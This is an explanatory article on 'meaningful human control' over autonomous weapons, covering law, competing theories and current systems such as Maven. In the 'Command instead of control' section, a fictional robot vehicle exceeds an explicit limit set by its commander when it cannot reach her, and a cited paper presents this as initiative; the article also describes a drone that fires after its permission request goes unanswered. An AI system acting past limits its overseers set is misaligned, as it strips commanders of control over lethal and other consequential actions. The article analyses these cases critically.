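# Meaningful human control over lethal decisions by autonomous weapons

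## Weapons that choose their own targets and the demand for human control

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have owned a few such weapons for decades, many of them built to shoot down missiles. Cheap drones and image-recognition software have made many more kinds possible, and these have brought demands that attacks stay under "meaningful human control". This means that people keep enough understanding, judgement and power over an attack for it to count as their own decision. Governments, lawyers and ethicists who accept the phrase still disagree about how much control is enough and why it should be required.

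The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*). To engage a target is to attack it. The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override. It is based on how little a person has to do after switching the weapon on and does not mention artificial intelligence, so landmines and missiles that home in on radar signals also qualify. States have argued for years in Geneva over an official definition.

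### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy guns behind a front line. First it looks for possible targets by collecting drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and reports from people. Then it identifies what it has found, since a shape under a tree may be a working gun, a wrecked one or a tractor. It selects which gun to hit first and which weapon to use. Someone decides whether to go ahead. The army strikes, then assesses the damage and may start over.

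A lethal decision involves several judgements. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), separates the finding that an attack will hit only lawful targets, the weighing of civilian harm, and the decision to attack. It also raises the question of whether people need the same control at every stage. Software can do part of each, and much of this automation is uncontroversial. For example, a drone that flies itself to a map reference and waits there for orders automates only navigation. The dispute is over automating what the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the critical functions, which are acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

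The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American and allied warships, can carry out nearly the whole sequence by itself. Its crew switches it to automatic mode when they expect missiles. Its radar then finds incoming objects, its computer uses their speed and course to work out which ones threaten the ship, and the gun fires and checks whether it has hit. No sailor could do this in the seconds available. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal controls on weapons, gives the usual defence of such guns, which is that the operator understands what the sensors react to and controls where and for how long they are on. Few harmless objects approach a warship with the speed and course that trigger the gun.

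A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors detect something to attack. According to UNIDIR, the Harpy, an Israeli model built to hunt radars, was already in service in 2014 and needed no human approval of the specific target. Another munition might carry software that reacts to the heat pattern of armoured vehicles, an example from Article 36 (2016). The person who launches it chooses the area and the kind of target, but does not know which vehicle the munition will hit, when it will strike, or who will be nearby. The weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) therefore proposes that officials who review new weapons work out what else, including people, might fit the same profile.

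The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US armed forces, is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the attack to people. According to GZERO Media, it gathers video, intelligence and other information from the battlefield on a single map, where AI picks out possible targets. During the 2026 war with Iran, Maven and Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, together recommended what to hit and with which weapon. An officer accepts or rejects each proposal, whether the target is a missile launcher, a building or a person. Defense One (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that AI tools in the Iran war helped gather intelligence, pick targets, plan bombing missions and assess the damage afterwards, which leaves people the decision and the strike itself.

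### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats usually sort these arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it. Maven has an officer in the loop, and the Phalanx crew is nominally on the loop. With a munition that nobody can call back after launch, the human is out of the loop.

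The borders between these categories are not sharp. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, describes a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving within a given zone. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop, even though its commander can turn it off, as a human on the loop could. It puts the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence in the same category, because all three select and attack targets by themselves at a pace that people can hardly monitor. Changing a weapon's settings can also move it from one category to another. According to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. They have no automatic firing option, because the company fears that the guns would shoot Ukrainian soldiers. "We can enable it," its representative said,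 once there is more experience from the front.

Under this scheme, decision-support software looks harmless because an officer approves every strike. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed on 11 March 2026 that American forces were using AI in the war with Iran, and said that humans always make the final decision. He may be right, but the worry is whether their approval amounts to real control. If software has found a building, labelled it a headquarters, put it at the top of a list and recommended a bomb, the officer may have little time or independent knowledge with which to disagree. Article 36 does not count it as control when a person simply presses a button in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness".

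In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before the system existed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes around the clock, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. Many officers work in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target, but it gives an idea of how much checking they had to do. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites reports that the Pentagon was also using AI to evaluate whether its targeting was legal. If those reports are correct, software was involved in deciding whether to strike as well as in finding targets.

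### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out its rules on attacks, three of which recur throughout the debate.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians. A gunner may fire on an enemy tank but not on a civilian bus behind it.

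Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. For example, an army may not destroy a crowded apartment block to kill one lookout on the roof.

Attackers must take precautions to comply with the other rules. They must verify the target, reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that proves unlawful. For example, a drone crew about to bomb an ammunition store might see a school class walking past the gate and hold fire until the children have gone.

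None of these rules was written with software in mind, and proportionality is the hardest of them to program. Article 36 observes that nobody can say where the tipping point between harm and advantage lies, and that finding it "requires a moral judgment". The organisation also argues that the Protocol's duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" fall on human beings, and that a munition reacting to a heat pattern is only carrying out a process whose lawfulness a commander has judged in advance.

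### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The group Article 36, named after the provision of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review new weapons, considered this promise too loose. A 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had described a drone that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor, and had called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on data from its own sensors. The ministry held that this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Somebody always sets some parameters before an autonomous weapon starts work, so a government could call almost any arrangement human control. Article 36 therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

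A Commons debate that June supported the concern. A minister repeated the promise and added that some defensive systems could already operate in automatic mode, but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters" (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Article 36 had called this sort of control insufficient two months earlier.

Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) announced the paper and the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that seeks a ban, on 23 April 2013. When government experts met in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, many states welcomed the idea of meaningful human control as a basis for discussion. UNIDIR explained the phrase's appeal that same year. Diplomats can use it without knowing any engineering or predicting how the technology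 will develop, and it names something that most governments say they want to keep. It also fits a body of law that already holds people responsible for attacks, and it leaves room for ethics.

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" also helped it gain support, because people who disagreed about what control requires could all use the phrase. UNIDIR noted that for some, control means that a person makes every critical decision, above all the decision to attack a given target, while for others a reliable and predictable design is enough. Heather Roff, a researcher who developed the idea with Richard Moyes of Article 36 from 2014, recalls in CERL's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. Article 36 said publicly that "meaningful" marks a threshold negotiators still have to define, and that "appropriate"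 or "sufficient" would also need defining. A decade later, Roff complains that many people take the phrase to mean that a person must fire every shot, when its inventors had in mind the rules and procedures by which people govern a weapon's use.

### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Most drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine still have pilots (Hunder, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*, Reuters, 2026), and Ukraine works on the principle of keeping a human in the loop. Autonomy is used mainly at the end of the flight. The BBC reports that Ukrainian troops use software that lets a drone lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres alone. They use it because the drone can then keep going when the enemy jams its radio link.

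Some Russian models seem to go further. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's forces, showed the BBC an intercepted drone that sent and received no signals and could find and attack targets on its own. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025, Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U, a strike drone that identifies and selects its own targets. It also lists the Geran-4, a 2026 drone with machine vision that detects and strikes targets by itself. These accounts come from the Ukrainian side, and while a captured drone is good evidence of what the hardware can do, it is much weaker evidence of how often Russian crews let it choose targets.

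Other observers deny that the threshold has been crossed. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws that conclusion from more than a dozen interviews. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that such drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Euromaidan Press counts only single systems that navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot, while ship guns have met the American definition for decades.

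Decision-support systems have spread faster, and their existence is not disputed. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven. The effect of these systems on civilians is harder to establish. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, but this does not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. At a hearing in Washington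 in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, expects the pressure to grow. He told Hunder that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, and that human involvement would then slow decisions down. An army would then have a strong motive to remove the person from the decision, and anyone who wants to keep a person involved has to explain why. What must people know and be able to do before an attack counts as theirs? Can a machine tell a fighter from a civilian, or judge whether the harm would be excessive, well enough to make human judgement unnecessary? If it could, would there still be a reason to want a human to decide who dies?

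## What makes human control meaningful

Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars carried on trucks that move around a strip of farmland beside a town. She launches a loitering munition that circles for up to two hours, searching for the signal this type of radar emits, and dives on the first source it detects. Nobody chooses which truck it attacks or can recall it after launch. Whether this counts as her own attack depends on what meaningful human control consists of, and the three fullest accounts disagree about that.

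Article 36, the advocacy group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", judges control by what the commander knows and whether she can still react. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology judge it by whether the people and machines together respond to human reasons. Two Italian scholars focus on which choices a person has to make.

### What the commander must know and be able to do

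*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), written for a meeting in Geneva, lists four things that give people control over a technology. In another paper for that meeting, Article 36 applied the list to attacks.

The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. A predictable weapon responds in ways its users can expect. A reliable one seldom breaks down, and when it does, it fails without causing harm, for instance by disarming itself. A transparent one lets users find out which goals it is pursuing and why it acts as it does, through an interface built for "the practical user and not for an ideal user in a lab".

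The user also needs accurate information about the result she wants (including the harm she wants to avoid), about the weapon, and about the place where it will operate. The place matters because a sensor that works predictably over open water can be unpredictable in a street. How the weapon destroys things matters too, because a heavy warhead that throws fragments across a field threatens people whom a narrow, focused charge would not endanger.

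Meaningful control also depends on timing. A person must start the attack while her information is still accurate, and if the weapon runs for a long time, something must be able to intervene when the facts change. Roff and Moyes accept a person, another machine or a procedure in this role, and what counts as timely can range from picoseconds to days.

The last element is accountability. Roff and Moyes count it as part of control because people who expect to answer for an outcome behave differently beforehand. Accountability extends beyond the commander to those who built the weapon and those who supplied her information.

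These elements apply to design, purchase and training before a war, to decisions about attacks during it, and to finding out who failed after it. Decisions about attacks matter most, since the duties in the law of war apply to each attack. On this view, a general who orders forces to clear a province of radars has not controlled the strikes that follow. Someone lower in the chain of command must judge each attack, and a weapon may not begin another attack without a human order.

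That rule requires a limit on what counts as "an attack", and the law does not set one. A single attack can include several strikes on several objects. Article 36 imagines a weapon that hits the vehicles of a group one by one. If the group is in a small area that the commander knows, this may be reasonable. As the vehicles spread out, she knows less about what surrounds each of them, and at some point her legal assessment is no longer reasonable. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "an attack" until commanders assess whole operations at once. An operation can look acceptable overall and still contain unlawful strikes. Roff and Moyes leave it to political choice how much of each element is enough.

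Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, had arrived at similar conditions by comparing what campaigners said with how armed forces already use weapons. They want people to decide consciously, with enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and to use tested weapons that they have trained on. They give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot has seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control, so for them neither distance nor dependence on machines rules it out.

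### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that policymakers and engineers lack a theory of control, and takes one from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that a person is responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a neighbour in danger across the street and recognise the reason to help, but be unable to go out because the process behind his actions doesn't respond to that reason. A brainwashed person does respond to reasons, but someone else planted them, so the process isn't his own.

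Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its interface and its crew as one process of this kind, through which people act. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is how the system would respond if the facts were different. For example, a system that meets it would detect children at the target if there were any, report none if there were none, and change its behaviour accordingly, as the people behind it have reason to want.

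Good test results alone are weak evidence that a system is reliable. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without fail, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A target-recognition system can rely on a similar shortcut, and tests will not reveal this unless they include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

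*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* applies the theory to cars and stresses that it differs greatly from engineers' usual idea of control. Under the theory, control depends on how closely the system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, even if the controllers hardly operate it.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but the crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander may answer for a munition she can no longer influence, provided she understood what she was launching. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders today have that understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists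 what a general would have to assess, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular battle, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once.

In their most telling case, nobody means any harm. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept responsibility for the weapon but overestimate its capabilities because they have had too little training. Nobody understands both the weapon's limits and their own moral responsibility for its use, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

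The theory does not require anyone to be close to the strike in time or place. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that good planning could sometimes replace that decision, though they don't believe that existing procedures guarantee it.

Human control does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control, because it tracks her reasons. That result would help a prosecutor, but it exposes a weakness in the account, since whether a weapon is under control depends on whose reasons it has to track. These can be the reasons of commanders, designers, legislators or policymakers. The account's proponents concede that people with different values may disagree about whether a given weapon is under control.

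### Three roles and five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, argue that human control is meaningful when people fill three roles, each of which answers a main objection to autonomous weapons. Machines make mistakes that a human would easily notice, so a person must act as a fail-safe who stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. It may be impossible to punish anyone for a machine's choice, so people must be involved in a way that lets a court hold them accountable. And if decisions about life and death belong to moral agents, a person must make them.

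To settle how much of the attack people must then keep in their own hands, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which one to attack |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
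| 4 | Selects and attacks targets | Watches, and can override or abort |
| 5 | Selects and attacks targets within a mission set at activation | Nothing further |

The proposed default for every weapon is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions, each written as an if-then rule. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities, and the "then" part sets the level. For example, if a weapon only shoots down incoming rockets, as Israel's Iron Dome does, then level 4 may be enough. If people chose the target during planning, level 3 may be enough, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 3 is also the minimum for weapons that attack people in places without civilians, such as the sentry robots on South Korea's border with the North, because somebody must check whether an enemy is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through wounds,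 sickness, surrender or capture). An ability to loiter, learn or operate in swarms makes a weapon less predictable and moves the requirement back towards levels 1 and 2. None of these exceptions allows level 5.

Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer to vary the required level of human control by weapon and target rather than apply a single rule. The Dutch government had held that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this to some extent for known targets, but think it dangerous for a weapon that searches for its own targets. Requiring strict control everywhere would be excessive, because it would cover missile defences for which a milder form is enough.

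The scale's weakness is that it doesn't measure how carefully an operator reviews each target. An officer who works through the proposals of Maven, the American targeting system, is at level 2 or 3 whether he studies each one or approves it without scrutiny. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want states to train operators not to trust machines blindly, and to build systems that can explain their choices in terms operators understand. They admitted in 2019 that such explanations were hard to get from neural networks.

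### The munition near the town

The sensor on the commander's munition goes some way toward satisfying Article 36's elements. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks, points out that some military equipment emits frequencies that civilian objects generally do not. She can therefore predict fairly well what kind of thing the munition will hit, but much less well what will be next to it. In two hours a truck can drive from a field to a clinic's car park, where her knowledge of the field is useless, and she has no means of intervening.

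It also matters whether she knows that there are radar trucks in the area. If she only hopes that some will turn up, she has hardly judged an attack on a specific military objective. On this account the strike probably falls short of meaningful human control, but she could fix that with a smaller area, a ten-minute flight, or a radio link that lets her call off the munition. Article 36 does not say how many of these changes she needs.

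Tracking depends on what the munition would do if children were playing around the truck. It would still dive, because it senses only radar waves. If the commander wants to spare civilians, as the law requires, the munition does not track her reasons. Far out at sea it might, because situations it cannot recognise rarely arise there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars, which can stay under control despite handling cyclists badly if separate lanes keep cyclists away. If the commander does not care who is near the truck, the munition does track her reasons, and the attack is hers and possibly a crime. An abort button changes little here unless the person holding it can see the children in time. A future munition that recognised bystanders and broke off its attack by itself might be under meaningful human control without an abort button, as long as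 somebody understood the munition and accepted responsibility for it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini need much less detail. The munition operates at level 5, loiters, and searches for targets of opportunity with civilians nearby, so the default applies and a person must choose the truck. A better sensor would not change this, and neither would an abort button, because they accept a veto alone only for defensive weapons. If the commander had picked out one particular truck beforehand, level 3 might be enough, provided someone confirmed before the dive that the surroundings were still clear.

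The three accounts would disagree most if the munition spotted bystanders more reliably than any operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept it, and Article 36 might do so for a single attack within a small area, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would still refuse it unless states had agreed on an exception. Their rule would be the easiest to write into a treaty, because it depends on whether a person makes the choice and not on how well a machine would have made it. But it could forbid a strike that would have been safer had the machine made the choice, and allow one in which the human choice was a formality. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory explains better why a formality is worthless, though it gives an inspector little to measure.

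### Is the concept too vague to enforce?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become "an empty platitude" and, if it took hold in international discussions, could lead to bad policy choices. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, found in 2025 that the phrase still did not provide a clear and enforceable standard. Zamani's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025; LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems) shows that the original 2013 paper already used the phrase in two ways, both for something a government should commit to and for the line beyond which a weapon is forbidden.

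Zamani also objects to the list of elements that states gave the UN Secretary-General in 2024, which includes the ability to interrupt or deactivate a system. Read literally, the list could rule out munitions that cannot be recalled after launch, even though it is fairly easy to say who is accountable for them, because a person activated them. It could also allow software that plans whole military operations and replaces the staff who used to make the decisions, because that software may have an off switch.

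Article 36 replies that any other adjective would also need defining, and that the phrase was always meant to start that work. Some of the defining has since been done. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) reports that three ways to limit these weapons in practice are now widely accepted: through the weapon's settings, its operating environment, and what people do while it is running. Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules are as concrete as many provisions in arms treaties.

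The objection is therefore a fairer criticism of the slogan than of the theories behind it. But nobody has settled how large an area or how long a flight is too much. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a philosophical paper from 2025, still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law, and Roff complains in the CERL essay of "sliding goal posts".

Zamani would keep meaningful human control as a guide for the people who write rules and review new weapons, but not use it as a test on the battlefield. The advocacy group Article 36 had a counterargument in 2016, which was that a weapon can loosen the standard used to review it. Reviewers assess whether a weapon can carry out lawful attacks, and that standard becomes looser if the weapon encourages armies to treat a two-hour hunt across a district as one attack.

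### Does the law require control or only lawful results?

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. It requires weapons and methods to comply with its rules, and Trabucco sees little to suggest that an autonomous weapon that passes a legal review must also be under human control. Trabucco also criticizes the three elements that Article 36 proposed in 2013, which were information, a positive human action and accountability. The article argues that attackers already have a legal duty to inform themselves, that requiring a person to start each attack gives up the speed that makes the weapon attractive, and that accountability comes after the event and so has no effect on how the system performs.

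Article 36 argues that, however capable machines become, the duties to take precautions and to weigh harm against advantage fall on people, who can fulfil them only if they have enough control to act on their judgement. A programmer who builds the assessment into the machine in advance abandons the case-by-case approach that the rules presuppose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roff and Moyes that accountability works before harm occurs, since their tracing condition is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent it.

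This reply is partly right. The rules do address human beings, and a commander cannot hand her legal duties to a munition. But they do not say how long before the strike she must exercise her judgement, and Article 36 itself concedes that existing law does not straightforwardly impose narrow limits on autonomous weapons. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, takes a middle position, describing control as whatever measures, human or technical, keep an operation within the commander's intent and the law. That would sometimes require close human involvement, but at other times the machine could operate without it.

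Horowitz and Scharre distinguish supporters who see human control as a means of complying with the law from those who see it as a separate principle, on a par with proportionality. The second group thinks a weapon without meaningful human control should be illegal even if it could obey every existing rule, so it has to explain what those rules miss. Horowitz and Scharre find three possible answers in the debate: nobody may be accountable when a weapon malfunctions, killing calls for a morally responsible person, and a faulty weapon might attack many wrong targets. The last is a safety problem that better engineering could reduce, but the other two concerns would remain even if the weapon rarely failed.

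Trabucco wants to keep the idea of human control but look for it in more places. The article imagines a drone that spots enemy fighters in a vehicle fifteen seconds away from a residential area. It asks its operator for permission to strike, gets no answer, and fires with one second left, killing six people who were not fighters. Public debate then focuses on whether the operator had control. Trabucco would also ask about the developers and the planner who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, because somebody decided that silence would count as permission. This is close to Roff and Moyes's idea of control before, during and after a war, so the two sides are closer than the legal dispute suggests.

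### Judgement instead of control

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and argued in a 2018 paper that the term "human control" may obscure the real difficulties. An operator can control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgement, pressing the button by reflex whenever the computer recommends a strike. A machine can also sometimes carry out human intentions better by taking control away from a person. The US Air Force has a system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The paper adds that the appropriate amount of judgement varies, and that less human involvement may be better for some missile defences.

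Roff thinks that the two phrases say essentially the same thing. The American paper's example of a person pressing a button reflexively is the same one Article 36 uses to show what does not count as control, and both sides hold that legal duties fall on people, not weapons. Using the word "judgement" does not necessarily make the standard more lenient. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* summarises a December 2016 paper by Roff, which found that autonomous weapons would need serious restrictions for commanders to remain able to make the judgements the law requires.

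Judgement and control differ, however, in the case of the radar trucks. The commander may judge carefully at launch that the farmland is empty. If a surveillance drone shows her a school bus beside the truck an hour later, she can judge that the attack should stop but has no way to stop it. If she has an abort button but cannot see the target area, she has control but no information on which to base a judgement. She needs both, and the negotiators in Geneva now use both words. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in warfare, argues that an attack needs a minimum of human agency whichever word one prefers.

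The choice of adjective may matter more. Less human control can count as "appropriate" in some situations, and the American paper says that US policy deliberately permits weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting. Article 36 prefers "meaningful" because it expresses a general principle and has a human connotation that more administrative words lack. The American paper argues that technology would soon make any fixed international standard obsolete.

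A further proposal, "appropriate care", focuses on the commander's conduct. *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, says this would require commanders to hold back a system that might break the law, even if doing so exposed their own troops to more risk. The organisation thinks armed forces also need firm limits on which decisions they may delegate.

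### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would drop the word "control" because they think it implies a simple machine and a person who micromanages it. Such supervision depends on a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed that armies want from autonomous systems. Their alternative, "meaningful human command", extends mission command to machines. In mission command, a practice with Prussian roots, a commander says what to achieve and why, sets limits on risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how. A machine would likewise act by itself within the commander's intent, and could divide up its task and delegate parts to other machines. Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, used it for a tighter arrangement in which instructions set out in advance what a system may do in various situations, modelled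 on the directives that patients leave about their medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional robot vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to check with her if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour around it would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards.

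The paper presents this as the initiative expected of a good human subordinate, and with a casualty on board, it was probably what the commander wanted. But the vehicle also exceeded an explicit limit when nobody could answer. By the same logic, a munition that lost contact could widen its own search area because its orders were to destroy the radars.

Roff and Moyes had already argued in 2016 that a commander's legal responsibility for subordinates depends on "effective control" over them, so a change of vocabulary does not remove the need for control. They also criticised the comparison with soldiers because its proponents had not shown how a machine, which is neither a moral nor a legal agent, could be subordinate in the way a soldier is. Hepworth and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines. They also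 accept that machines can meet the requirements of shared understanding, intent and initiative only in some contexts.

Hepworth and colleagues also define control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, which is narrower than anything Roff and Moyes proposed. If control includes rules and limits that people set beforehand, it already covers much of what they call command. The two sides still disagree about whether a machine may set those limits aside when it can't contact anyone.

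## Limits set before the weapon is released

A commander who can neither watch nor recall a weapon has to make all her judgments about the attack before she launches it. Armed forces already make many of their judgments before launch. Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Before take-off, other people have approved the target and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot flies within range, presses the release switch when the computer suggests it, and never sees the compound. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control over an attack, and that most of them do their part well before anyone releases a weapon.

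The comparison is limited because the planners of that mission knew which compound the bombs would hit, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon does not know its exact target. Given this uncertainty, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, sets a strict requirement for the user. It treats the strike on each object the weapon selects as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, allowing for any changes she can reasonably foresee.

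On the ICRC's view, a two-hour search for targets across a district cannot count as one attack, as Article 36 feared it might, though the ICRC acknowledges that others define an attack differently. It also accepts that if several strikes serve to destroy a single objective, such as an air-defence network, the commander may value each strike as part of the whole when weighing it against civilian harm.

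Nobody could make such an assessment for a weapon that roams a province for a week, so the user has to limit what can happen. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that meets in Geneva, lists the main limits, which cover the type of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. The draft also says that a weapon should not be able to change its own mission significantly, and that it should be possible to switch it off or have it disable itself.

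### Limits on the target

Fewer harmless things fit a narrow target profile than a broad one. To rely on a profile, a commander must know what the sensors measure, which readings trigger a strike, and what else in the area produces the same readings. She must also know how darkness, weather and enemy decoys affect those readings. In the ICRC's examples, a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

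Even a perfect target profile can fail, because an object's legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops and then returns to carrying passengers. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops. A weapon launched in the morning to destroy it could find the same bus in the afternoon and kill the passengers. A better camera would not prevent this, because the weapon would have identified the bus correctly.

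Programmers can also give the weapon a list of places it may not strike, such as schools and hospitals. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote with the ICRC, lists this as a possible control. The list protects only places that somebody has marked, so it will not protect a family sheltering in an unmarked barn.

### Limits on area, time and number of strikes

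To set an effective limit on the area where a weapon may operate, a commander must know who and what is inside it, and to set one on time, she must also know how long that information will stay accurate. The two limits depend on each other, and SIPRI finds that greater mobility and longer operation generally make a weapon's effects harder to predict. Civilians may enter the area after launch, and the fighting itself can drive them there, as when shelling forces people out of a town and onto a previously empty road.

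Militaries can try to keep civilians out of the area where the weapon will operate. At sea and in the air, they declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft away. On land, they can put up barriers and signs, but according to SIPRI, fences and warning signs around minefields proved ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

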